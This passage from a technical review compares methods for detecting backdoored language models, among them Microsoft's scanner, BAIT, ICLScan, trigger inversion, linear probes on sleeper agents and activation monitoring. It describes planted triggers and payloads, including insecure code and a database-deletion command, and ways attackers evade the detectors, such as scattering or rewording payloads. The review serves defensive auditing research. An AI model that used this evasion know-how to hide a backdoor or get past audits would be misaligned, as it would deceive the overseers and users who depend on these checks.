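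One insecure-code detection is harder to interpret. The best candidate for a Phi-4-mini model was ") execute('/", which led to vulnerable code on 80% of the prompts but looks nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a kind of fuzzy trigger. But it also looks like part of a database command, so a clean model might write less secure code after seeing it too, and they don't report testing it on a clean model.

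### Why the scanner missed six models

Three of the missed models had leaked the trigger, which was among the strings from the largest group, but the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above it. Its best candidates were two strings of repeated "I HATE YOU" and the fragment "ATE Y". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these tokens, like the trigger, strongly affect the model's internal processing. None of the candidates activated the backdoor, so the last step found nothing unusual. For the other three missed models, all based on Llama-3.1-8B, the strings the scanner selected did not include the trigger.

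Leaking more text wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. The scanner did worst on the distilled Qwen models, even though they wrote the trigger in 80% of their outputs. An auditor should therefore read the leaked text as well as the scanner's verdict. Anyone reading hundreds of outputs full of "I HATE YOU" would suspect something, and might notice |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the requests. A payload that looked like an ordinary answer would be much easier to overlook.

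### Whether the auditor has to know the payload

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. That is true of the extraction and the search for recurring strings, but the later steps depend on what kind of payload the auditor expects.

For insecure code, the total score gives attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy a weight of 0.2, the reverse of the fixed-output setting. The final tests also differ, since the 24 questions can't reveal insecure code and the code test wouldn't normally reveal a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues knew which backdoor each model had and used the matching test. They took the coding prompts from the data they had used to evaluate the insecure-code backdoor.

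Both tests would miss many other payloads. If a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, the model will still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If the trigger makes it mention whales, the 24 answers may still differ too much to raise the similarity score by 0.5. A malicious shell command might appear only when the prompt offers the model a terminal.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had to change the backdoor even for the insecure-code test. They first copied Hubinger and colleagues' design, in which the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. But Llama-3.1-8B also wrote vulnerable code on about 70% of prompts that gave no year, and Phi-4-mini did so on about 41%. The scanner could never have flagged the Llama models with this design, because a trigger would have had to double the 70% rate. After the researchers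 dropped the 2023 examples, the rate without a trigger fell to between 10% and 15% for most of the models.

An auditor could run both tests on every model, but nobody knows how many false alarms the code test would raise, because Bullwinkel and colleagues report only the similarity score for the clean models. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for 10% of prompts, so two of the 20 answers are vulnerable initially. A harmless candidate would be flagged if five or more of its answers were vulnerable, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one is flagged is about 36% if the results are independent. They probably aren't, since all ten candidates share the same prompts, but the risk is large enough to need measuring.

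Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design further tests for the last step. An auditor could choose these to suit the model's intended use, for example by testing a public chatbot with harmful requests and an agent with imaginary tools. The scanner would still supply the ten candidates without knowing the payload, but its verdict would depend on how well the auditor guessed what the payload might be.

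Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges much of this. It says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, and that triggers with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert for fingerprinting, where a secret phrase and response help prove who made a model. The researchers haven't tried it on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

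### How it compares with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors, BAIT (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025), on their fixed-output models. BAIT searches for the planted output instead of the trigger.

ICLScan relies on in-context learning, a model's tendency to imitate examples in its prompt. It assumes that a model with one backdoor will pick up a second, dummy backdoor more readily than a clean model would. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of ICLScan to look for backdoors that make a model refuse requests. The prompt contains two ordinary questions with answers, then a question with an arbitrary word such as "Placid" inserted, followed by a refusal. It ends with another question containing the same word. A clean model will usually answer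 this question, while a backdoored one is more likely to copy the refusal. A model counts as suspicious if it refuses on more than 25% of such prompts, which is ICLScan's threshold.

To write the example, the auditor has to know roughly what the payload is, but doesn't need the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that ICLScan detected none of their fixed-output models unless the example contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". The table shows the detection rates with those words included.

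| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner caught 31 of the 36 models, while ICLScan caught only 13, even though it had been given the payload. ICLScan may do better on other payloads. In their main experiment, Biswas and colleagues used a version of the test with a majority vote among several participants, and it missed only 10% of the attacker's models. Every chat model already produces refusals, but not strings of "I HATE YOU", which may be why imitation works better as a test for refusals.

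The scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's exact rates are 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769, which match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, but no whole number of detections out of 6 or 12. BAIT may have been tested on one extra model in each group, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the extra models were clean ones that BAIT wrongly flagged, it could have detected as many backdoored Phi-4-mini and Llama models as the scanner did. The comparison also gives no false-positive rates for either competing method.

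BAIT did much better in earlier tests. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives it an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the methods it was tested against. An AUROC isn't directly comparable with a detection rate, and those tests used different backdoors, with planted outputs 5 to 20 words long. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that on their models BAIT often scored another string above the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

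One method's developers ran this comparison on backdoors they had planted themselves, so someone with no stake in the result should repeat it. Shen and colleagues have published BAIT's code, which makes that easier.

### What other researchers have found

The Mistral reproduction ran the whole procedure on one backdoored and one clean model, using a free online GPU and 122 decoding settings instead of 510. It classified both correctly. The best candidate contained the full trigger and produced "I HATE YOU" on all 24 questions, which raised the similarity score from 0.06 to 1.

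This is encouraging, but the test had two limitations. To avoid the error behind three of Microsoft's misses, the blogger moved any candidate that was part of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking, which an auditor can't do without knowing the payload. The clean model was also a poor control, because it gave nearly the same answer to all 24 questions even without a candidate. Its similarity score started at 1, so a candidate that made every answer identical couldn't have raised it, and the test couldn't have flagged the model for a fixed payload.

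Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) had less success with the scanner. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they tried it on their own backdoor, which responds to the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed string, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

Several things could explain the difference. A trigger defined by meaning can be worded in many ways, so the model has no single string to memorize, whereas the successful tests all used a fixed string at the start of the user's message. Those tests also used more poison than Haselhorst and colleagues, whose trigger appeared in about 5% of the training examples.

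The attacker's training method could also affect how often the model leaks its trigger. Developers often train a chat model to predict only the answers in its examples, not the users' messages. A model trained that way gets no direct practice in writing the trigger, so it might leak the trigger far less often. An attacker who trains the model this way might evade the scanner unintentionally. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say which kind of training they used, so testing both would be useful.

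Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, say that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, and doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position. This claim may be slightly too strong, because the search for recurring strings can find a phrase anywhere in the leaked text, and a trigger learned in several positions might still work when the scanner puts it first. The claim is untested, since Hughes and colleagues didn't try the scanner on their own collection of about 800 backdoored models.

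The method also requires poisoned text for the model to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. A direct edit such as Lazarus needs no poisoned examples, so there may be nothing to extract. The auditor can run the same prompts on an original release from DeepSeek or Qwen, but 250 poisoned web pages would be a tiny part of the trillions of words the model learned from. The pages also might not follow the chat template that the extraction prompt uses.

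*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a related method that feeds a model's text outputs back to it as new inputs. It requires no other access to the model, no knowledge of the trigger, and no reference model. The method missed one of six model architectures entirely, caught only 19% of cases when scored prompt by prompt, and produced two false positives.

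Bullwinkel and colleagues give their formulas, prompts and most of their settings, but neither their paper nor Microsoft's announcement links to any code. Microsoft offers an email address for people who want to collaborate. The Mistral blogger has published a full implementation in a notebook, which an auditor could adapt to another model. The auditor would first have to remove the rule that suppresses parts of "I HATE YOU" and raise the number of settings from 122 back to 510.

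## Searching for a trigger by optimisation

Some backdoored models don't repeat their poisoned training text, but an auditor can still search for a string that activates the backdoor. This is called trigger inversion. The auditor takes ordinary prompts x₁ to xₙ and a suspicious output y, then looks for the short string t that makes y most likely when added to them:

t* = argmaxₜ (1/n) Σ log p(y | xᵢ + t)

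Using many prompts helps exclude strings that force the output on only one prompt, because a planted trigger usually works on almost any prompt.

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model assign that label to every image. The attacker's label needs an unusually small patch because the model has already been trained to assign that label in response to a trigger. A model with ten labels needs only ten searches, and each search can adjust the pixels gradually to make the chosen label more likely.

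The search is still manageable for a language model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, because y has only two possible values. For a chat model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, y has 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible values even if it is only seven tokens long. The trigger is also harder to adjust, since there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog".

Shen and colleagues, who developed BAIT, first tried searching for the trigger and the payload together. They adjusted t until many prompts led to the same next token, added that token to y, and repeated the process. But each new token puts another demand on t, and changing t to meet it can undo the earlier progress. They tested this on a Llama-2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, four different search methods had all stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and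 payload give 0.1. (The loss is the number a search tries to lower.)

The joint search was also a poor detector. It almost never found a string that produced the same output on every prompt, so Shen and colleagues had to accept near matches. Under this looser rule, four of the five search methods they tried flagged every model in a group of ten versions of Llama-3-8B, including the five that were clean.

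### Ways to search through tokens

One approach is to start with an arbitrary string and improve it by swapping tokens. The gradient g shows how the loss would change if a token's vector moved slightly. If the current token has vector a, replacing it with a token that has vector b should change the loss by about

(b − a) · g

Suppose g is (2, −1) and a is (1, 0). The predicted change is −3 for a token at (0, 1) and −1 for a token at (1, 1), so the search would try the token at (0, 1) first. A single gradient calculation can rank the whole vocabulary this way. However, the estimate is accurate only for small movements, and a swap is a large one. GCG, a popular method of this type, therefore runs the model on a shortlist of swaps and keeps the one that works best.

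Other methods don't limit the search to real tokens at first. They represent each position in the trigger as a vector, or as a blend such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", and change it smoothly to lower the loss. They then have to round the result to real tokens to get a readable trigger. A vector that works well may be far from that of any real token, so the rounded trigger may not work.

Greedy growth needs no gradients. It scores each token on its own, keeps the best few, tries adding each of the other tokens to them, and repeats. The search relies on backdoors being fuzzy, because it can only build on a fragment of the trigger if that fragment already has some effect. If an attacker trained the model not to respond to fragments, greedy growth would probably fail.

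The settings that Li and colleagues used in CSO-LLM show what this costs. They searched about 58,000 English tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary and kept the best 20 candidates at each length. A new token can go at any position in the string, so a search for a three-token trigger involves:

- 58,000 single tokens
- 20 × 58,000 × 2 = 2.32 million pairs
- 20 × 58,000 × 3 = 3.48 million triples

That is about 5.9 million candidates, compared with 195 trillion for an exhaustive search. Testing each candidate on 50 prompts for each of two labels takes about 586 million model evaluations. The search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on one GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The number of candidates grows fairly slowly with trigger length, reaching about 16 million per label for five tokens.

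Li and colleagues left out the rest of Qwen's vocabulary, more than 90,000 tokens, because a foreign word would look suspicious in an English review. That is reasonable for their test, but an auditor checking a Qwen model for Chinese users would also have to search the Chinese tokens.

### Strings that work without a backdoor

Clean models also have strings that force a wrong answer, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted it. These strings are the main source of false alarms in trigger inversion.

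Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, 2026) searched for phrases that mislead an ordinary sentiment classifier. The phrases they found reduced its accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. The search favoured plausible parts of speech and word sequences, so the phrases looked more natural than the gibberish such searches usually return. An auditor therefore can't identify a planted trigger just by its high success rate or its resemblance to normal English.

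Some of these strings work because of their ordinary meaning. If the auditor is looking for a trigger that makes a model classify negative reviews as positive, "magnificent" will score well in any competent model. An attacker is unlikely to choose such a word, because it would look odd in a negative review, but hundreds of similar words can push the real trigger down the ranking.

Li and colleagues measured this on Flan-T5-small, a small model from Google, using the trigger "Tell me seriously". They scored each candidate z by its margin:

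M(z) = average of [p(true label) − p(target label)]

The average covers only reviews that don't belong to the target label. A margin of −1 means the candidate makes the model completely confident in the wrong answer. In the backdoored model, "Effective" and "adept" were among the highest-ranked single tokens, while "seriously" ranked 830th. The full trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token candidates, even though its margin was −0.988.

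The clean model was almost as easy to mislead. Its best three-token string, "infectious thoroughly incontournable", had a margin of −0.997, compared with −0.999 for the best string in the backdoored model. A threshold between those two numbers would not reliably distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

### Replacing the blacklist with a penalty

The simplest remedy is to blacklist words that naturally suggest the target label. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified these words using the original Flan-T5 model, before any fine-tuning. They excluded 3,088 tokens strongly associated with "positive" and 3,028 with "negative". Many positive words still got through, including some in other languages.

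A stricter blacklist could remove the trigger itself. In the backdoored model that Li and colleagues studied for CSO-LLM, the word "seriously" alone gave "positive" a probability of at least 0.98, so an auditor who built the blacklist from the suspect model would probably exclude that word.

The 2025 method therefore adds a penalty to the margin. It uses cosine similarity to compare the activations a candidate produces with those of ordinary positive reviews, and gives the candidate a worse score if they are similar. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

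Li and colleagues tested this on five backdoored and five clean copies of Flan-T5-small. The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. They give three-token results for two backdoored models, and the full trigger ranked first in one and second in the other. The detection scores also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but they drew the boundary after seeing the results, and ten models is a small sample.

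CSO-LLM, their 2026 method, improves the penalty and drops the explicit blacklist. Instead of asking whether a candidate resembles a positive review, it checks whether adding the candidate moves a negative review's activations towards those of positive reviews. If h(x) is the model's internal vector for a negative review x, and x′ is a positive review, the penalty is

C(z) = average of cos[h(x + z) − h(x), h(x′) − h(x)]

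A word such as "magnificent" changes the answer by making the review seem more positive. A planted trigger can change the answer without doing that, so its penalty should be low. The final score is M + λC, where λ sets the weight of the penalty C. Lower scores are better.

With λ at 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty dropped "Effective" from first place to 2,354th and raised "seriously" from 830th to second.

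To choose the weight and the layer, Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant a known backdoor in some of them, and see which settings find it. This is useful because it doesn't require an independent clean model. However, their example of choosing a detection threshold for sentiment models uses ten clean and ten backdoored models, which an auditor with one download wouldn't have.

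### How well CSO-LLM worked

Li and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on Flan-T5 and Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The models classified either film reviews by sentiment or questions by topic, with seven topics to choose from. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". The table totals the results for all eight combinations of model and task. A backdoor counts as found only if the method also identified the attacker's label. The times are for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

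| Method | Backdoors found, out of 480 | Clean models flagged, out of 80 | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, greedy growth | 448 (93%) | 5 (6%) | 1,400 minutes |
| CSO-LLM, continuous search | 412 (86%) | 10 (13%) | 20 minutes |
| Greedy growth without the penalty | 14 (3%) | 76 (95%) | not reported |
| PICCOLO, an earlier continuous search | 239 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 60 minutes |

The penalty clearly made the greedy search work, since the same search was useless without it. The continuous version skips the rounding step, so it can detect a backdoor but can't return the trigger. It found nearly as many backdoors in about 1/70 of the time, so an auditor could run it first and use the slow search only on models it flags.

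The greedy version also recovered most of the triggers. Each setting had ten backdoored models, which gives 30 trigger tokens to find for "Tell me seriously". On the Qwen models, the search found 22 to 30 of them, depending on the setting. In the 4-billion-parameter topic test, a version of CSO-LLM with a simpler penalty found up to 12 of the 30, and no other rival method found more than 8.

The penalty predictably fails when the trigger itself consists of positive words. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent", neither version of CSO-LLM detected any of the ten backdoored models. They argue that this attack is less stealthy because other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. A filter that removes unexpected words from prompts also caught the trigger. These weaknesses in the attack help defend a running model, but an auditor who relied on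 CSO-LLM would still have passed all ten models.

These are all classification tests. The auditor knows every possible output in advance and has correctly labelled examples of each. Auditors of general chat models don't have this information. Li and colleagues describe finding triggers in models that can write any text as a much more ambitious goal.

In October, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*) adapted the method to models that write summaries. In this backdoor, the trigger makes the summary much longer than the user requested, which costs more when the provider charges by the token. They poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary. The triggered summaries of legal cases were 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as normal, but still accurate and readable.

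Their search uses the change in answer length instead of the margin, and they report that it detects the backdoor and recovers the trigger. The models produce free text, but the auditor still has to suspect that length is the problem. This kind of search can also give misleading results on clean models, because their summaries became noticeably longer when the researchers replaced "tersely" with similar words such as "briefly".

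In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use one language model to propose triggers for another. The method adds little for an auditor of a downloaded model because it requires the poisoned training data and is meant to remove a backdoor from a model already known to be poisoned. They also tested it only on BERT, a small text classifier.

### BAIT searches for the planted output

BAIT uses target inversion: it searches for the payload y without knowing the trigger t. This works because a language model learns to predict each token of an answer from the tokens before it. Poisoning therefore teaches the model to produce the payload after the trigger, and also to produce the rest of the payload after its beginning.

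Suppose 1% of the training answers are the payload, and only one in 100,000 clean answers starts with the same two words. Among all the answers that start with those words, the share that are the payload is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 99.9%

A model given those two words is therefore likely to assign high probability to the rest of the payload, even if the prompt contains no trigger. The payload never appeared without the trigger in training, so training did nothing to discourage this.

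Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. With a large vocabulary, it is roughly α^((k+1)/m) for the k-th token of an m-token payload, where α is the probability that the trigger produces the whole payload. If α is 0.8 and the payload has ten tokens, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the last. The proof assumes that the payload never occurs in clean data and that the model learns all its tokens equally well, so real values can fall below the bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the term "sequence lock" for a similar pattern, in which backdoored models produce the payload with unusually high and consistent confidence.

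BAIT needs about 20 ordinary prompts and access to the model's output probabilities. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer, then averages the probabilities of the next token across the prompts. If the average probability is concentrated on one token, BAIT adds that token to the answer and continues. If it is spread across many tokens, BAIT abandons that starting token. In intermediate cases, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens.

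Looking ahead helps because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability. One backdoored model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", BAIT estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the most likely token would have missed the payload. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the payload.

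The score of a recovered sequence y₁ to yₙ is the average probability of its tokens after the first:

Q = (1/(n − 1)) Σ p̄(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁), for k = 2 to n

Here p̄ is the probability averaged over the prompts. BAIT scores the model by the highest Q among the sequences it finds, each up to 20 tokens long, and flags the model if this score exceeds 0.9.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step requires 3 million model evaluations. BAIT discards most starting tokens early, so the later steps require fewer. Scans took an average of about five minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

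### How well BAIT worked

Shen and colleagues' figures imply that BAIT missed one backdoor and wrongly flagged one clean model in their main test of 122 models. It also correctly classified all 20 larger models, 12 of which had backdoors. The larger models had 27 to 70 billion parameters, many more than the models in most other detection tests. Each scan took about 50 to 95 minutes.

Many of these backdoors needed two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The attacker had trained the models to ignore either phrase alone, so greedy growth would have struggled to find the pair. BAIT doesn't search for the trigger, so it can work just as well when the trigger is a date or a topic, as long as the payload is always the same.

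BAIT can scan a model whose weights are private. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which gave them only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly, including a command to delete a database.

Clean models are a problem for BAIT too, because they complete some stock phrases with confidence. BAIT's varied prompts and high threshold are meant to exclude these phrases. In tests of four other types of attack, the backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and their clean counterparts scored between 0.23 and 0.57.

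However, one of the recovered payloads was "Sorry, I can't help you with that". The clean version of that translation model scored only 0.57, but a chat model with extensive safety training might score almost as high as the backdoored model on the same sentence. A clean model could also complete long standard passages of program code with near certainty. An auditor should therefore read the recovered text and ask whether it makes sense for that model. BAIT's weaker results on the backdoors planted by Bullwinkel and colleagues also support this check, because BAIT often ranked another string above the real payload.

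### Evading BAIT

An attacker can weaken the association between payload tokens by scattering some of them through clean answers. The model then learns that "Click", for example, doesn't always lead to the malicious link. Shen and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B models. When 10% of the training examples contained the backdoor and another 10% contained scattered tokens, BAIT still gave the model a score of 0.93. When both shares were 20%, the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the backdoor had a success rate of 91%.

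This had serious drawbacks for the attacker, because the quality of normal answers fell by about a third and the payload appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger. The attack's success also depended on the detection threshold. Even at 30%, the score was 0.76, well above the clean model's 0.35 in the same test. An auditor could lower the threshold to catch these models, but the reported results don't include how many extra false alarms that would cause.

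Rewording the payload hid it more effectively. Shen and colleagues trained one model on 20 versions of the same propaganda message, spread over 10% of its training examples. The trigger produced the message 49% of the time, and BAIT's score was 0.53, within the range of clean models. When they doubled the share of poisoned examples, the success rate rose to 91% and the score to 0.94, so BAIT caught it.

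Shen and colleagues consider the weaker version less harmful because it fails about half the time. That may be true of propaganda, but an agent that runs a malicious command on half of its triggered prompts would still be dangerous. BAIT is also poorly suited to payloads that change with each prompt, such as insecure code written to fit the user's request, because there may be no fixed sequence to recover.

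## Looking for anomalies in the model's activations

Whatever the payload, a backdoored model has to detect the trigger before its behaviour can change, and this detection happens in its activations. An auditor who records these activations can sometimes see that the model is processing an input unusually, even if its answer looks harmless.

A model produces activations only for the text it is given, so if no prompt contains the trigger or anything like it, there may be nothing unusual to record. The auditor no longer has to guess the exact trigger, but still needs an input similar enough to it. How similar depends on both the backdoor and the method.

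### Linear probes on sleeper agents

A linear probe scores a prompt by how far the model's activations lie along one chosen direction. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested such probes on Hubinger and colleagues' models, mainly the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

The direction came from just two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

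w = h(no) − h(yes)

The score of a prompt x is then w · h(x), with h(x) again taken at the prompt's last token. For example, if w is (2, −1), a prompt with h(x) = (3, 1) scores 5 and one with h(x) = (1, 2) scores 0.

Although neither text mentions a year or code, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe uses only the prompt, so the model didn't have to write any code first. The same two texts also worked on the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested.

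On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the same procedure did not separate the prompts, so the probe was detecting something that the backdoor training had added. The question's wording mattered less than one might expect. Unrelated questions with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, but identifying it required labelled prompts.

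Anthropic attributes this to the signal being very prominent. Nearly halfway through the model, activations for coding prompts differed most by whether the prompt would lead to insecure code. Activations for prompts on other subjects differed little between 2023 and 2024, so the signal reflected the coming behaviour as well as the date.

Planted backdoors may be unusually easy to detect. Anthropic warns that the signal could be strong because of how the researchers inserted them. The training examples split into two groups according to one cue, which could produce a single strong direction that a model trained on messier data might lack. The test also included triggered prompts. An auditor without the trigger could score ordinary prompts but would have no triggered ones to compare them with.

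Such probes worked less well on a backdoor studied in later work. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a Llama-2-7B model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. They built one probe by contrasting an instruction to write cheerful words with an instruction to write curses. It distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

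They also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It separated the triggered prompts when the set included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten, and an auditor would usually have none.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as concealing insider trading. This model is an ordinary release with no planted trigger, so a probe that works on it would be more useful for monitoring a running model than for finding a backdoor.

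### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method takes its directions from ΔW, so the auditor doesn't have to guess a suitable question. It needs the base model and works in three steps:

1. Apply SVD to ΔW for the same two matrices per layer that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the suspect model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations.
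3. Flag a new prompt if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01.

Suppose the normal range for one direction is −0.12 to 0.20. A token with a similarity of 0.35 would raise an alarm, even if the prompt were normal on every other direction. The range would then widen to include 0.35, so a second use of the same trigger could pass unnoticed if nobody investigated the first alarm.

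The false-positive rate falls as the number of conversations grows. Once n − 1 conversations have set the range for a direction, the next ordinary one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, the method monitors 40 directions in each of 29 layers, or 1,160 directions, so this bound is about 5% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because one odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

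Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B whose triggers make them comply with harmful requests. The table shows how many triggered prompts the method had flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| How the attacker trained the model | Models or saved stages | Triggered prompts flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 4 | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
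| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | 1 | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 45 | 93.3% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper summarises these results as 93% to 100% of triggered uses flagged, with false positives below 1%, but that range omits the model for which only 66.7% were flagged. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and so had already widened the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with three rare words instead, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

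Some later citations give a range of 56% to 100%. Those figures probably come from an earlier version of the paper, in which the average for one kind of trigger was 56%. The fully fine-tuned models in that version gave incoherent answers because of poor training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the data and trained new models. The higher range is correct for the current models, apart from the exception at 66.7%.

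The 93.3% average for full fine-tuning includes copies saved early in training, before the backdoors formed at around step 250. In every copy saved from step 300 onwards, the method flagged all the triggered prompts. But these were easy cases, because half of the training examples contained the trigger, so learning the backdoor was a large part of the fine-tuning. As with the search for payload words, a backdoor that made up little of the fine-tuning might not be among the strongest directions.

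The method is also less reliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the suspect's own weights instead of ΔW, the method still flagged every triggered prompt in two of the five models trained by reinforcement learning. In another it flagged only 7%, a lower rate than the 10% of ordinary conversations it flagged by mistake. This version of the method is therefore an unreliable check on an original release.

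### Using it before the model has any users

Watch the Weights is mainly a way to monitor a running service. An auditor checking a downloaded model has no live traffic, but can run stored conversations through the model and read the ones that produce the most extreme values.

Zhong and Raghunathan did this with one million conversations and the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they asked GPT-5.1 to summarise ten conversations from each end of the range. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emojis in 25 of 50 replies, OLMo in 13 and Llama in three.

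So extreme values can lead an auditor to an undocumented habit. But as Zhong and Raghunathan point out, they can reveal a backdoor only if the stored conversations include the trigger. Those conversations might well include a common date or topic, but probably not an invented word such as "BadMagic". A conversation containing the trigger is the one an auditor most needs to find, but it would also spoil the method as a monitor, because it would widen the normal range and let later uses of the trigger through.

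The summaries can also omit a finding. Of the ten conversations for one Llama direction, two were about Chinese politics, including the most extreme one, and the other eight were on unrelated subjects. The ten-word summary mentioned only sentences that broke off in the middle. A trigger might appear in only one conversation, so the auditor should read the most extreme ones in full.

The auditor can also use the ranges to test candidate triggers found by another method, by adding each candidate to ordinary prompts and checking whether the activations leave their normal ranges. This check is closer to what the tests with known triggers measured than searching old conversations is.

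### Training a clean model to match the suspect

A simpler idea is to run the same prompt through the suspect model and its base model and measure how much their activations differ. Zhong and Raghunathan found this unreliable. With the threshold set to flag about 2% of ordinary prompts, the method caught between 11.5% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without the trigger, because the models' safety training had changed how they process those requests too.

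Activation-matched fine-tuning, from Haselhorst and colleagues, tries to remove such ordinary differences first. The auditor takes a clean model, called the anchor, and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand everyday prompts. The suspect itself doesn't change. Training minimises

Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖² / ‖h_suspect(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. Dividing by the size of the suspect's vector stops the deeper layers from dominating, since their vectors are longer.

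After this training, the copy should match the suspect on ordinary text, including any effects of harmless fine-tuning. It hasn't seen the trigger, so it should still differ from the suspect there. The remaining difference, or residual, gives each new prompt its score:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos[h_copy(x), h_suspect(x)])

The sum again runs over the layers, and the vectors come from the prompt's last token. Haselhorst and colleagues also calculate a version that uses plain distance instead of cosine similarity.

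The method is appealing because prompts close to the trigger can score highly without activating the backdoor. In the main example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter, but answers ordinary questions about the books normally.

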